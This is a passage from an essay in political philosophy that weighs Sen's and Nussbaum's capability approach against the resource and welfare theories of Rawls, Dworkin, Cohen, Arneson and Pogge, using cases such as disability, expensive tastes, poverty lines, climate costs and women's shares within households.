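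A welfare theorist can reply that disability usually makes people unhappy and that checking each case would cost too much, so officials should simply give wheelchairs to people who cannot walk. Survey evidence supports the first part of this reply. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas reported on two national surveys that had questioned the same people repeatedly. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for somewhat shorter periods. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. If happiness follows a bell curve, someone who started in the middle would end up less happy than about two thirds of people after the smaller fall, and less happy than nine in ten after the larger one. In 2008 the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who also used British survey data,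 found more recovery. They estimated that people regain 30 to 50 per cent of the life satisfaction they lose, and that recovery is less complete when the disability is severe.

So the welfare theorist is right that disability and unhappiness go together, and Sen's contented man is less typical than he may seem. But suppose an official already knows that Tim is happy. The rule of thumb then gives the official no reason to provide the wheelchair, but most people would think there was still a reason to provide it.

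The estimates also suggest a problem with using satisfaction to measure need. If people regain up to half of their lost satisfaction while they still cannot walk, a survey will show up to half of the damage as repaired. Some of that recovery may be a real improvement, as when a man takes up chess and makes new friends after an accident. But a man who has stopped hoping for anything may give the same answer to the survey. Sen worries mostly about this second kind of adaptation. He argues that people who have been poor for a long time, such as beggars and landless labourers, learn to take pleasure in small mercies. A government that measured need by satisfaction would then do less for them the longer their poverty lasted.

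### Expensive tastes

Rawls and Dworkin avoid this problem by ignoring how satisfied people are, so they also give nothing extra to people who are hard to please. Cohen agrees that some of these people have no claim, but he thinks Rawls and Dworkin give the wrong reason. Dworkin's example is Louis, who deliberately trained himself to want ancient claret and plovers' eggs and now needs them to be as happy as other people. Dworkin refuses him extra money on the grounds that no expensive taste creates a claim to more resources, while Cohen refuses it because Louis chose to develop the taste.

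The two reasons lead to different policies when a person did not choose his taste. Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford, and Fred loves fishing, which he can easily afford. Paul's life is much less pleasant as a result. Their shares pass Dworkin's envy test, since Paul could go fishing as often as Fred does, but Paul hates fishing and cannot help it. Cohen would have the community subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns already subsidise leisure centres. He thinks egalitarians should compensate people for bad luck and hold them responsible for their choices, whether the disadvantage lies in their resources or their tastes. On this view, someone who recklessly ruins his own health has no better claim to compensation than Louis.

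Dworkin makes an exception for cravings. He is willing to treat a taste as a handicap if the person wishes he did not have it because it frustrates his plans or causes him pain. Cohen replies that some people never reflect on a craving enough to wish it away, and it would be unfair to help them less for that. Also, a man who loves a kind of music that is expensive to hear may regret the price and still not want to lose the taste. Cohen later made this point central, and held that what matters is whether a person is responsible for his taste being expensive, which may depend on prices he does not control.

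The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that the origin of a taste matters. He thinks a person's claim to help in satisfying an intense interest is equally strong whether the interest began with a decision or grew out of chance encounters. In his view, expensive tastes give people no claim to help because they are peripheral, meaning that people could easily have lacked them. Cohen answers with two people who have equally expensive interests that neither can now give up. One took up the interest knowing what it would cost, and the other acquired it without realizing it. Cohen thinks we could say that justice requires us to help the second person, but that only charity requires us to help the first.

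Many people will share Cohen's view of the pair, but a government would find it hard to act on, because it would need to know how each citizen acquired each taste. Cohen jokes about an inspector from the Ministry of Equality who asks, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" He thinks such intrusion is a reason to limit how far a government pursues equality, but that it does not show which kind of equality justice requires. Rawls would not separate these two questions, because he wants a measure that citizens can apply publicly. Sen's short 1979 list of basic capabilities does not help Paul either, since it includes nothing like photography.

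### Painful arms

Cohen's main example against Dworkin is a man who has lost the use of his legs and also has something wrong with his arms. He can move them better than most people can, but afterwards he feels severe muscle pain. An expensive medicine would prevent it, and Cohen is sure that egalitarians would supply it even if it cost as much as a wheelchair. Since the man does not lack the ability to move his arms, Cohen concludes that we would be helping him because of the pain, which is a loss of welfare.

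Cohen supports this by distinguishing difficult actions from costly ones. Carrying a friend to Heathrow on the back of his bicycle would be extremely difficult for him but not costly, since he enjoys that kind of challenge. Writing the friend a cheque for £500 would be costly but not difficult. For the man in the example, moving his arms is likewise costly but not difficult. Someone might object that the man lacks the capacity to move his arms without pain. Cohen agrees, but he thinks that anyone who has to describe the capacity this way is appealing to welfare in the language of resources.

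In *Sovereign Virtue* Dworkin answered that a condition that makes pain inescapable without expensive medicine is plainly a handicap, and that his insurance scheme can deal with it because nearly everyone would want cover against severe pain. This is a good answer about policy, but people would buy the cover because pain feels bad, so providing the medicine is still a response to how the man feels, as Cohen says.

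### Midfare

The medicine also illustrates Cohen's criticism of the word "capability", since it changes what happens to the man when he uses his arms but does not enable him to do more with them.

Cohen credits Sen with noticing midfare, the stage between having a good and enjoying it, which earlier philosophers had largely neglected. But he thinks Sen described it in two ways without seeing that they differ. Sometimes Sen wrote of what goods do to people, which is midfare as a whole, and sometimes of what people are able to do, which is only part of it. A baby is better off for being warm and fed, although someone else dresses and feeds it and it has no choice. Even when an adult feeds herself, much of the value of being nourished doesn't depend on her having done so herself.

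Cohen developed the charge in *The Quality of Life* (1993), where he observed that spraying the insects that carry malaria benefits people who do nothing. Sen, whose chapter follows Cohen's, replies that freedom does not require a person to control the outcome herself. People want to live without malaria, so a public spraying programme gives them the life they would have chosen, and in that sense makes them freer. Sen also holds that achieved functionings matter alongside the freedom to achieve them.

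The reply works reasonably well for adults, who have views about malaria that a government can respect or ignore, but it is less convincing for babies, who have not yet formed any. It also uses the word "freedom" very broadly, since a stroke of luck could then make someone freer merely by giving her something she would have chosen. It seems better to accept Cohen's distinction and say that justice concerns both the state people are in and the options they have. Sen's theory loses little by this. The option of eating matters for someone who fasts, while for someone in severe pain, ending the pain matters most.

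### Arneson's opportunity for welfare

Cohen himself thinks people should have equal access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare. He admits he cannot say systematically what counts as an advantage, or how to weigh one kind against another. The philosopher Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, kept welfare as the only measure. A theorist must decide whether justice concerns outcomes or opportunities, and separately whether to measure them in resources or in welfare. Dworkin had compared equal outcomes in welfare with equal opportunity for resources. In *Description of Research*, Arneson recalls thinking that Dworkin had overlooked equal opportunity for welfare, which Arneson found more promising than either.

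On his proposal, people have equal opportunity for welfare if, when they reach responsible adulthood, the best course of life that each could reasonably be expected to follow has the same expected welfare for everyone, as do the second-best courses, and so on down. If Maria's three possible courses would bring her 80, 60 and 40 units of welfare, Tom's must bring him the same. If Maria then takes the third course out of carelessness and Tom takes the first, she has no claim on him. But if the first course requires planning ahead and severe depression makes that impossible for Maria, she could not reasonably be expected to follow it, so it does not count as one of her opportunities.

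Equal opportunity for welfare deals with Louis, who had the same chances as others and used them to acquire a taste for claret, but not with Tiny Tim. Cohen adds the case of Jude, whose modest desires mean he needs less money than other people to be equally happy. Jude reads Hemingway and develops a love of bullfights, and now needs more money than before, though still less than others do. Because he could have avoided the new taste, equal opportunity for welfare gives him nothing towards a trip to Spain. Cohen would pay for the trip, since Jude would still have fewer resources than other people and no more welfare. Dworkin would give him a full share regardless of his tastes. Cohen prefers his own answer but admits he is uneasy about it, because it counts both resources and welfare without a rule for weighing them against each other.

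Arneson later moved towards an objective account of welfare, on which a person's life goes well if it contains things that are good for her, whether or not she wants them. On this account Tim's immobility can itself reduce his welfare even if he is cheerful, which brings Arneson closer to Sen. Arneson still disagrees about freedom. By 2000 he was arguing that justice should focus on the functionings people achieve rather than their capability to achieve them. His support for the capability approach is therefore limited, as the title of his chapter in *Measuring Justice*, *Two cheers for capabilities*, suggests.

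### The reluctant worker

Pogge asks about a psychological difference that affects what people produce as well as what they enjoy. Suppose Ann and Sam are equally productive workers, but Sam finds work painful. A resource theorist can offer them the same job at the same wage and regard their shares as equal. A capability theorist can reply that Sam's capability set is smaller because, unlike Ann, he cannot earn a living without suffering.

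Pogge analyses what a worker contributes as the product of three factors:

contribution = hours × intensity × natural endowment

Sam's pain does not appear in the formula. It affects how hard the work is for him, but an employer who pays for contribution has no reason to record it. The formula also shows why it would be hard to adjust people's pay for differences of mind, even if we wanted to. Suppose Ann produces 48 units in eight hours, or six an hour. That could be an intensity of 2 multiplied by an endowment of 3, or the reverse, and her employer can't tell which from her hours and output. Asking her won't help if the answer affects her wage, and neither will an aptitude test, because people could do badly on purpose.

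Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* that talented people are more likely to strive conscientiously, other things being equal, and that "there seems to be no way to discount for their greater good fortune". Effort therefore depends partly on endowment, and he concludes that rewarding people for moral desert is impracticable.

Cohen finds this hard to reconcile with what Rawls writes about tastes. Rawls holds that citizens have only "some part" in forming their preferences, yet they bear the whole cost of expensive ones. He also holds them partly responsible for their efforts, yet they deserve no reward for them. Cohen suggests that if we cannot tell how much of someone's effort deserves credit, the sensible rate of reward is somewhere between nothing and everything. Rawls could reply that the man who loves expensive wine receives the same share as everyone else, so he is penalized only if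 we measure his share by welfare. Rawls treats effort similarly, since those who try harder may earn more, but only because their higher pay helps the worst off, not because those who try harder deserve it.

This has an unwelcome consequence for people with lesser talents. Say Ann has an endowment of 3 and works at an intensity of 2, so she produces six units an hour. Ben works equally hard, but his endowment is 2, so he produces four units and earns two thirds of her wage. Carl has an endowment of 4 and works at an intensity of 1, so he also produces four. Under the difference principle, the government should raise the lowest incomes, but it cannot tell that Ben works harder than Carl. If it tops up everyone who earns 4 to 5, Carl benefits as much as Ben. Ann could also work a third less hard, produce 4, and lose only one unit of pay. If many people did that, there would be less to share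 out, and past some point higher top-ups would leave the worst off with less. The government has to stop there, probably well short of equal pay. Ben is therefore worse off than he would be if officials could tell him apart from Carl.

Hours of work are easier to deal with, and Rawls used them to answer part of the problem. He suggested that the index of primary goods could include leisure, so that people who choose to surf all day would count as having extra leisure in place of income and would have no claim to public support. This deals with someone who does not turn up for work, but not with a man who turns up and works slowly, whether because he is lazy or because working causes him pain.

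If Sam's pain has a treatable cause, the government would do better to offer him treatment than to adjust his wage, just as it would offer medicine to the man with painful arms. A painkiller is of little use to someone who is not in pain, so people have less reason to make false claims for it than for cash. A reluctance that no treatment can relieve is harder to address. Higher pay might be fair to Sam, but anybody who disliked work could ask for it.

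### Depression, gloom and low motivation

Severe depression is in some ways an easy case for all the theories. It keeps people from working, seeing friends and looking after themselves, so a capability theorist can record it as she would a broken leg. Rawls can treat it as an illness that leaves a person below the level of a cooperating citizen, and Dworkin's insurance buyers would want cover against it. Arneson can count the suffering directly.

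The theories disagree more sharply about ordinary gloom. Cohen observes that grumpy people are bad at turning resources into welfare, and that it is often unclear whether we should blame or pity them. A gloomy man can hold a job and go to parties, but he enjoys them less. Rawls and Dworkin give him no extra help, while Arneson should help him if he cannot reasonably be expected to change. The capability approach's answer depends on which functionings count. Sen includes being happy. Nussbaum's list includes being able to have pleasurable experiences and avoid unnecessary pain, being able to laugh and play, and not having one's emotional development blighted by fear and anxiety.

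Dworkin suspected that a measure which includes happiness becomes a welfare measure. Whether it does depends on how happiness combines with the other items. Suppose we score people out of ten for mobility and for happiness. Tiny Tim scores 2 and 10, and his neighbour scores 6 and 6. If we add the scores, both have 12 and Tim has no claim, so his cheerfulness again deprives him of a wheelchair. If everyone must instead reach at least 5 on each item, Tim falls short on mobility and his happiness cannot make up for it. A gloomy man who scores 9 and 3 falls short on happiness. Nussbaum's theory works in this second way, with a separate threshold for each capability, so she can include happiness without letting it make up for shortfalls in other capabilities.

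Her theory then has the opposite problem, since no government can bring everyone up to a threshold of cheerfulness. Nussbaum accepts this, and holds that governments should secure the social basis of such capabilities, for instance through laws that protect people from violence at home. For a depressed person, this would presumably include access to treatment. In practice, that is close to what Rawls does with self-respect. But if treatment fails, Nussbaum can still say that the person lacks something that matters to justice, while someone who counts only primary goods cannot.

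Low motivation can make it unclear whether a person has a capability. Suppose a depressed woman has the money for a train ticket and can walk to the station, but has not left her flat for a month. She has the capability to visit her sister if we ask only what she would achieve if she tried, but not if we treat her inability to try as a fact about her, like a bad knee. Cohen imagines in a footnote a man who cannot move his arms because he cannot face the thought of the pain that would follow. For him, moving his arms is difficult as well as painful afterwards. The woman may be in the same position, while her neighbour, who also stays at home because he finds his sister dull, is merely unwilling. The two look alike from outside, and officials who assess people for disability benefits have to tell them apart with the help of doctors and of what people report about themselves.

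## The linen shirt and the winter coat: custom, climate and public conditions

Depression can keep a woman in her flat even when nothing outside stops her. Other people are held back by what their neighbours expect of them or by the state of the place where they live. Adam Smith gave the best-known example of such expectations in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). The Greeks and Romans, he wrote, lived very comfortably without linen, but in most of Europe in his own time a day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Custom had made leather shoes necessary in England in the same way. Smith therefore counted as necessaries both the things that keep people alive and whatever custom makes it indecent for even the poorest respectable people to lack.

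### Absolute needs and relative goods

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), Sen brought the labourer into a dispute about poverty in rich countries. By the standard in Seebohm Rowntree's surveys of York, the share of the city's working class in poverty fell from 31 per cent in 1936 to less than 3 per cent in 1951. The Labour government told voters in 1950 that destitution was a thing of the past. The sociologist Peter Townsend thought the standard was too low. He considered people poor if their resources fell seriously short of what the average family in their community had. Using a poverty line 40 per cent above the basic state benefit, plus rent, he found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960.

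Sen welcomed this attack on official complacency, but he thought a purely relative definition confused poverty with inequality. In the winter of 1944–45, famine spread so widely among the Dutch that comparing people's relative positions could have missed it. Conversely, a man who can buy only one Cadillac a day, where others buy two, has less than his neighbours but is not poor.

Sen's solution was to separate the need from the goods that meet it. The labourer needs to be able to appear in public without shame, not just with no more shame than other people. What he must own to do this depends on what others own. Sen concludes that poverty is "an absolute notion in the space of capabilities", but that it often takes a relative form when we count goods. He compares this to enjoying an uncrowded beach. You can do so only if you know about the beach and others don't, but you want the empty beach,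 not an advantage over other people.

Many needs that have nothing to do with shame work the same way. Where schools assume every child has a television at home, a child without one will struggle to keep up, although a child in a poorer country can learn the same things without it. Where most families own cars, bus services may be poor, and a family without a car may find it harder to get around than a similar family in a poorer country. The goods people need for nourishment and shelter vary less between countries, which is why poverty looks absolute in poor countries and relative in rich ones.

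If the poverty line marks a real change in what people can do, a more equal distribution can mean more poverty. Suppose a labourer in Smith's time needed £20 a year to eat and dress decently, and one man had £21 while another had £10. Moving £2 from the first to the second would make their incomes more equal, but then neither could afford to dress decently. Someone who identifies poverty with inequality would say it had fallen, while someone who identifies it with being unable to appear in public without shame would count one more poor man. Sen therefore denies that a measure of poverty must fall whenever money passes from a richer person to a poor one.

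### Townsend's objection

Townsend rejected this solution in *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty* (1985). The Mexican poverty researcher Julio Boltvinik summarises his reply in *Peter Townsend y el rumbo de la investigación sobre pobreza*. Townsend granted that Sen's poverty line could move over time, unlike those of most people who call poverty absolute, but thought Sen had not shown the point at issue, that needs are absolute. He argued that even hunger is relative and social. He had written in 1962 that tea has no nutritional value, yet drinking it is part of British social life, so nutritional value alone cannot determine which foods people need. He also worried that governments would use Sen's language to claim that meagre benefits were more than enough to meet people's absolute needs.

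In a reply also called *A Sociological Approach to the Measurement of Poverty*, Sen (1985) argued that an absolute standard can change over time, differ between societies and cover more than food. It is absolute because we ask whether a person reaches a certain level, not how she compares with others.

This is a good answer to the charge that Sen cared only about bare subsistence, since his examples already included televisions and cars. It also deals with the point about tea, because the food and drink that custom requires also vary while the need stays the same. Boltvinik notes that Townsend never addressed the distinction between capabilities and goods, on which Sen's argument depends. Toru Yamamori, an economist who has also studied the exchange, thinks it ended in misunderstanding between two writers who both drew on Smith. Some of Townsend's followers still took Sen to be proposing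 only a more severe poverty line.

They did disagree about how quickly needs grow as a society gets richer. Dunn (2021), in *Necessities Laid Bare*, traces the purely relative view to the nineteenth-century writer Wilhelm Schulz, who held that needs grow in step with output. According to Schulz, a worker whose wage stays the same while output per head rises by a third has become a third poorer. (Dunn suggests he meant a quarter, since the wage relative to output has fallen to three quarters of its earlier level.) On this view, growth that raises all incomes in the same proportion does not reduce poverty.

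Smith thought that growth helped labourers by giving them cheaper and better clothes, and he did not count tea, sugar or ale as necessaries. Dunn reviews surveys from many countries that asked people which goods are necessities. He finds that the answers vary between societies, but that what people regard as necessary does not rise in proportion to average income.

Whether a person can take part in social life without shame also depends on which community she is compared with. A lawyer who lives among millionaires may be unable to entertain as her neighbours do, although she would feel at ease almost anywhere else. In an essay on Sen's two social capabilities, appearing in public without shame and taking part in the life of the community, Mark Peacock argues that a capability theorist must allow for what he calls the "affluent poor". This is a problem for Sen if shame is only a feeling, because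 the lawyer's claim would then depend on how sensitive she is, as it would under a welfare measure. Smith's wording suggests a better reading, on which a labourer without a shirt falls below a standard of decency that the whole country recognises, whether or not he minds, while the lawyer falls below only her neighbours' standard.

### Longer lives on lower incomes

In *Development as Freedom*, Sen applied the contrast between relative and absolute deprivation to length of life by comparing Black Americans with people in China and in Kerala, a state in southern India (Crooked Timber's *Sen's Development as Freedom*, 2003, reproduces the passage). Black Americans had lower incomes than white Americans but were many times richer than the Chinese or the Keralites, even after he adjusted for the cost of living. They were also more likely to survive infancy. But men in China and Kerala were much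 more likely than Black American men to reach old age. Black American women were about as likely as Chinese women to reach older ages, and clearly less likely than women in Kerala. Sen concluded that Black Americans were relatively deprived in income and, in their chances of a long life, absolutely more deprived than much poorer people.

Sen was describing the early 1990s. In 2023 life expectancy at birth was about 74 years for Black Americans and 78 for white Americans, compared with about 75 in Kerala and 78 in China. These figures include deaths in infancy, so they do not measure quite the same thing as Sen's. China has also become far richer since then, which makes the comparison with China less striking. Incomes in Kerala are still a small fraction of Black Americans' incomes.

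Sen attributed the contrast largely to social arrangements, including medical coverage, public health services, schooling, law and order, and the prevalence of violence. Violence cannot fully explain the contrast, because it kills far more men than women, and Black American women also did badly. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen had noted that people in Kerala consumed the fewest calories in India, on average, and lived the longest. He thought their smaller bodies explained part of this, but that medical services and how food was distributed also mattered.

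The comparison is a strong argument against judging a society by its average income. Pogge complains that Sen and Nussbaum occasionally argue this way, by comparing a plausible capability measure with a crude resource measure and then drawing conclusions about resource measures in general. To show that capabilities are the better measure, they would need to find something that even a sophisticated list of resources must leave out.

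### Shirts, clinics and coats as resources

Pogge goes through Sen's five sources of variation one by one, and argues that custom, public conditions and climate are not such things.

He thinks the linen shirt has no bearing on the dispute. A capability theorist could ignore custom by counting only capabilities such as nourishment and mobility, and someone who measured only income could still recognise that the value of an income depends partly on what others earn. He argues that a resource measure should include relative income, citing evidence that relative poverty harms people's health. He suggests that relative income could be one of the social bases of self-respect in Rawls's theory, perhaps as the ratio of a person's income to the median.

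That ratio is only a rough guide to what custom requires. Suppose a labourer in each of two countries earns half the median income, and the median is the same in both. In one country nobody minds old clothes, while in the other no employer will hire a man without a good suit. The two labourers have equal ratios, but the second has to spend more to find work. The ratio also stays the same when everyone's income halves, as Sen pointed out about purely relative measures of poverty, so Pogge would have to count absolute income as well. To weight the two, he would need to know how much being poorer than others harms people when their absolute income is unchanged.

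On public conditions, Pogge says he knows of no resource theorist who counts only private income. Anyone who did would presumably oppose most public spending, including on courts, public health and libraries. Pogge counts crime and the lack of protection against pollution as reductions in a person's resources. Rawls treats widespread violence as a threat to basic liberties such as freedom of movement, which take priority over income. So a Black American in a dangerous neighbourhood with poor clinics has fewer resources than his income suggests.

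This is persuasive, but someone still has to decide how to value a clinic. Rawls would have lawmakers enter health care at its estimated cost. The United States spends far more per head on medical care than Kerala does, so by that method Americans would seem much better supplied. A resource theorist can reply that national averages don't show how little of this care reaches poor Black neighbourhoods, which may well be true. But suppose two districts receive the same money for each resident, and people in one die ten years earlier. To find out whether the money is paying for the wrong things, officials have to look at what the services do for people's health.

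Pogge is less satisfied with how resource theorists have treated climate. He says they have paid it too little attention, and that Rawls does not discuss it. He suspects that Rawls relied on freedom of movement, so that if Susan could live where Bill lives but prefers a harsher place, she has no complaint about the weather. Pogge doesn't think this works, because the difference principle compares the jobs and wages open to people without regard to where the jobs are. Someone whose best option is to sell fast food in San Diego for $900 a month would therefore count as worse off than someone whose best option is the same job in Alaska for $910, although the Alaskan's extra heating and clothing cost more than $10.

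He proposes subtracting what people ordinarily need to spend to do their job or live where they do. He treats the Alaskan's heavy coat like the uniform a waitress or mail carrier has to buy. If winter costs an extra $60 a month, the Alaskan is left with $850 and is worse off than the Californian. The same method handles Smith's labourer better than the ratio does, since we can subtract the price of a linen shirt wherever custom requires one.

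### Whether the corrected list measures capability

Each of these corrections requires the resource theorist to ask what people need to function. Sen thinks Rawls's view required this question from the start, and that the capability approach only makes it explicit.

Pogge says in a footnote that referring to standard human needs does not amount to giving in to the capability approach, because a theorist who chose resources without regard to what human beings need would hold an absurd view that nobody defends. His view remains resource-based because, once resources have been chosen with those needs in mind, it compares only people's shares of them.

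To see what difference this makes, suppose a third worker has the same job in Alaska as the second, but has poor circulation and must spend another $80 a month to keep his flat warmer.

| Worker | Monthly wage | After standard costs | After the worker's own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Alaska, good health | $910 | $850 | $850 |
| Alaska, poor circulation | $910 | $850 | $770 |

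The third column shows Pogge's corrected measure, on which the two Alaskans are equally well off. This measure values a job by what it offers a typical holder, while a capability measure values it by what it offers the person who actually has it. The two measures will usually give the same results for comparing regions or deciding where to build clinics. They are more likely to differ on which individuals should receive help.

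The line between climate and body is also less clear than Pogge's method requires. The third worker would need no extra heating in San Diego, so his $80 cost results from both his circulation and the Alaskan winter. If Pogge attributes the cost to the climate, the measure should include it, but if he attributes it to the man's body, the measure should leave it out. He could answer that only costs ordinary people face count as standard, but then he must say who is ordinary. If most people over seventy need warmer rooms, a separate standard for them would be reasonable, and perhaps another for people with heart disease. Each added category brings the corrected list closer to a capability measure.

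A resource measure can also distinguish between causes of harm that a simple capability measure treats alike. Suppose violence shortens lives in one district by as much as radon, a natural radioactive gas, does in another. If we measure only people's chances of reaching old age, the two districts are equally badly off. Rawls would treat the violence as a loss of basic liberty and give it priority. Sen also accepts that it matters how people lose their capabilities, but he has to add this consideration to his measure of capability.

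Pogge's subtraction works only when a purchase would remove the disadvantage. An official can estimate the cost of the labourer's shirt or the fast-food worker's coat. But there is no standard cost to subtract when people despise someone because of her caste, or expect her to stay at home because she is a woman. In such cases, a resource theorist would have to show that her rights or opportunities are unequal.

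## Women at home and at work: norms, power and law

Custom can leave a woman worse off than a man in the same family or the same job. Her relatives may give her a smaller share of the household's resources. Or she may have the same money, schooling and legal rights as a man and still be less free, because people expect her to look after the children or because men harass her when she goes out. A resource theorist can object to unequal sharing in a family without appealing to capabilities, provided someone can measure the shares. It is less clear which resource a woman lacks when only custom holds her back.

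### Sharing within the household

Governments usually measure poverty by household. They divide a household's spending by the number of people in it and count either all its members as poor or none of them. Suppose a couple spends $7 a day and the poverty line is $3.20 a person. At $3.50 each, neither counts as poor. But if the wife gets 18.8 per cent less than her husband, he has about $3.86 and she has about $3.14, which puts her below the line.

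Aminjonov, Bargain and Colacce (2025) estimate that average gap in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Child Poverty in Consumption*, using surveys of 2.4 million people in 45 mostly poor or middle-income countries. At the $3.20 poverty line, they find that 29.5 per cent of women and 18.5 per cent of men are poor. Women receive significantly less than men in 23 of the countries and significantly more in two, Mexico and Panama. The gap tends to be smaller in richer countries.

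Most surveys do not record who in a family benefits from its spending, so some economists infer it from clothing, which many surveys list separately for men, women and children. They assume that the share of each person's resources spent on clothes changes in the same way as those resources grow, and that the family divides its money in the same proportions whatever the total. Suppose a husband and wife would each spend an extra 1 percentage point of their own resources on clothes if those resources doubled. If he has 60 per cent of the household's budget and she has 40 per cent, then when the budget doubles, the share spent on men's clothes rises by 0.6 percentage points and the share spent on women's by 0.4. The economists observe these two increases and use them to work out how the couple divides its budget.

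Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti checked a model of this kind against a survey of what each person consumed in Bangladesh, and found that it measured adult and child poverty accurately. *OLS estimation of the intra household distribution of expenditure* (2021) applies a simpler version to 12 countries. It rejects the assumption that families share equally, and reports large gaps between men and women in some countries.

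Brown, Calvi and Penglase (2021), in *Sharing the Pie*, used a different Bangladeshi survey, which began with 6,500 households. Interviewers asked the woman who prepared the food what went into each meal the day before and how much of it each person ate. In a typical family of four, they estimate that the man consumes 36 per cent of the budget, the woman 30 per cent, and the boy and the girl 17 per cent each. When they count poor individuals instead of poor households, the rate of extreme poverty rises from 17 to 27 per cent, and a third of the poor live in households that are not poor. Children and older women are especially likely to be among them.

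In the same survey, men and boys were more often underweight or stunted than women and girls, although men consumed more than women. Someone who compared only nourishment would conclude that men were the disadvantaged sex, even though women received a smaller share of the budget. A capability theorist would look at more than nourishment, but in this case comparing resources reveals an inequality that body measurements alone would hide.

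In sub-Saharan Africa, a household's wealth is a poor guide to whether a woman in it is underweight. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2019), in *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children Are Not Found in Poor Households*, examined surveys from 30 countries in the region. About three quarters of underweight women lived outside the poorest fifth of households, and about half lived outside the poorest two fifths. If wealth made no difference, the figures would be 80 and 60 per cent. Unequal sharing within households could explain this, but so could diseases that affect richer and poorer families alike. There is more direct evidence from India. GlobalDev's *Basic rights and Equality* describes Rossella Calvi's finding that unequal sharing can explain mortality rates among older women there.

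Sen lists distribution within the family among his reasons for preferring capabilities. Pogge replies that the two camps do not differ here, because both hold that justice concerns individuals. A capability theorist will say that the family leaves its daughters less able to live well than its sons, and a resource theorist will say that it gives them fewer resources. Sen has written that the bias against girls is easier to detect in their illnesses and deaths than in income figures. Pogge allows that this may be true, but he considers it a point about evidence, not about what the injustice is.

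That is right in principle, but the evidence matters a good deal to a government. Aminjonov and colleagues obtained survey data from 81 countries but could use data from only 45, mainly because 26 of the surveys did not separate men's, women's and children's clothing. Health workers, by contrast, can weigh girls in any of those countries.

### Bargaining and marriage law

In 1990 Sen described family life as "cooperative conflict". Family members gain by living together but have opposing interests in how they divide the gain, and the result depends partly on how each would manage alone. Suppose a couple has $100 a week together, but after a separation he would have $50 and she would have $20. If they split the extra $30 from living together equally, he ends up with $65 and she with $35. If the law instead divided the family's property so that each would have $35 after a separation, splitting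 the $30 equally would give them $50 each, even if they never separated. Sen added that beliefs also affect the division. A family may see a man's wage as a contribution and overlook his wife's housework, and she may not think of her interests as separate from the family's.

The political philosopher Susan Okin developed a similar argument in terms of resources. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), which Pogge cites as an extensive resource-based treatment of sharing within the family, she criticised Rawls for assuming that families are just. She argued that people in the original position would not accept marriage as it was if they did not know whether they were men or women. Girls who expect to raise children invest less in training for well-paid work. They then earn less than their husbands, so when a child arrives the couple loses less income if the wife gives up her job than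 if the husband does. She would then be much poorer than he would if they parted, which gives her less say in the marriage.

Okin proposed that employers pay half of a worker's wages directly to a spouse who does the unpaid work at home, and that both households have the same standard of living after a divorce. She also wanted good day care and parental leave. Her argument concerns income, property, working time and careers, and does not require measuring anyone's functionings.

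Nussbaum reaches many of the same conclusions from her list of capabilities, which includes security against violence at home, equal rights to property, and the right to seek work on equal terms with others. She argues that the state is already involved in family life, because the law decides who is married, who inherits, and whether a man who beats his wife has committed a crime. Her list goes further than Okin's proposals in one respect. A wife who receives half of her husband's wages has the resources Okin wanted for her, but she still falls short on Nussbaum's list if her in-laws will not let her leave the house.

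### Equal pay and unequal freedom

Suppose a husband and wife have the same degree and earn the same salary for a 40-hour week. Their home and children need another 35 hours of work, and by custom she does 25 of them. She works 65 hours a week and he works 50, so she has 15 fewer hours of leisure. A resource theorist can record this difference, since Rawls allowed that the index of primary goods could include leisure.

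If she gives up her job and does all the housework, she works 35 hours a week and he works 40. Suppose he shares his salary with her equally, as Okin would require. She then has the same income as he does and more free time, and she has turned down a job exactly like his. By these measures she is slightly better off. But he can have both a career and well-cared-for children by working 50 hours a week, while she would have to work 65 to have both. This difference appears only when we compare the combinations open to each of them, which make up their capability sets.

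A resource theorist can answer, as Pogge insists, that she too compares what people could have, not only what they end up with. She can describe the wife's job offer as a salary that comes with 25 hours of housework and the husband's as the same salary with 10, much as Pogge would subtract the price of a winter coat from an Alaskan's wage. This description is fair, and it works because housework takes time, which is easy to count. It does not require her to ask how well this particular woman turns goods into functionings, because the custom applies to women in general.

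Harassment is also fairly easy to describe in terms of resources. A woman may have the right to vote and live next to the polling station, but risk a beating if she votes. Rawls would say that her basic liberties are insecure, and Pogge demands that women's rights be equal to men's in practice as well as in law.

Rules at work can disadvantage women without mentioning them. Pogge's examples are rules that needlessly exclude people with small children, people below a certain height, or people who wear a chador (but not those who wear a yarmulke). He wants theorists to judge such rules by how they work in the society that has them. He admits that a theory of justice can contain the same bias if its list of standard human needs describes the needs of men. Capability theorists could make that mistake too, but Pogge concedes that they are "way ahead of most resourcists" in dealing with such bias,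 thanks largely to Sen and Nussbaum. He sees no reason why resource theorists could not catch up.

### Barriers or deficiencies

Pogge also objects that talk of conversion may harm the feminist case. Saying that women do badly because they are poor at converting goods into functionings suggests that they are naturally disadvantaged and that society owes them compensation. He thinks women instead suffer mostly because laws and customs attach all kinds of exclusions to their sex, and that they can demand the removal of those exclusions. He believes women could thrive without special treatment if they had equal and effective rights, equal opportunities and equal pay for equal work.

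Sen's notation does encourage this misreading, because it represents a custom and a bad knee with the same letter. But capability theorists do not have to accept Pogge's conclusion. Sexist norms and discrimination are social conversion factors, not personal ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the best way to enlarge people's capabilities may be to combat a sexist or racist climate rather than to raise incomes. Paying a woman extra because no firm will hire her does not enable her to work, so if being able to work is on the list of capabilities that matter, she still lacks one of them.

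The objection is stronger against a theorist who combines a person's capabilities into one score, because a larger income could then make up for exclusion from work. A government that wanted to raise women's scores cheaply might prefer to pay them rather than change how employers treat them. Pogge's view rules this out more firmly, because he regards the exclusion itself as the wrong. His claim that women need no special treatment is harder to accept, since equal pay for equal work does not help a woman who is recovering from childbirth.

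### Social endowments

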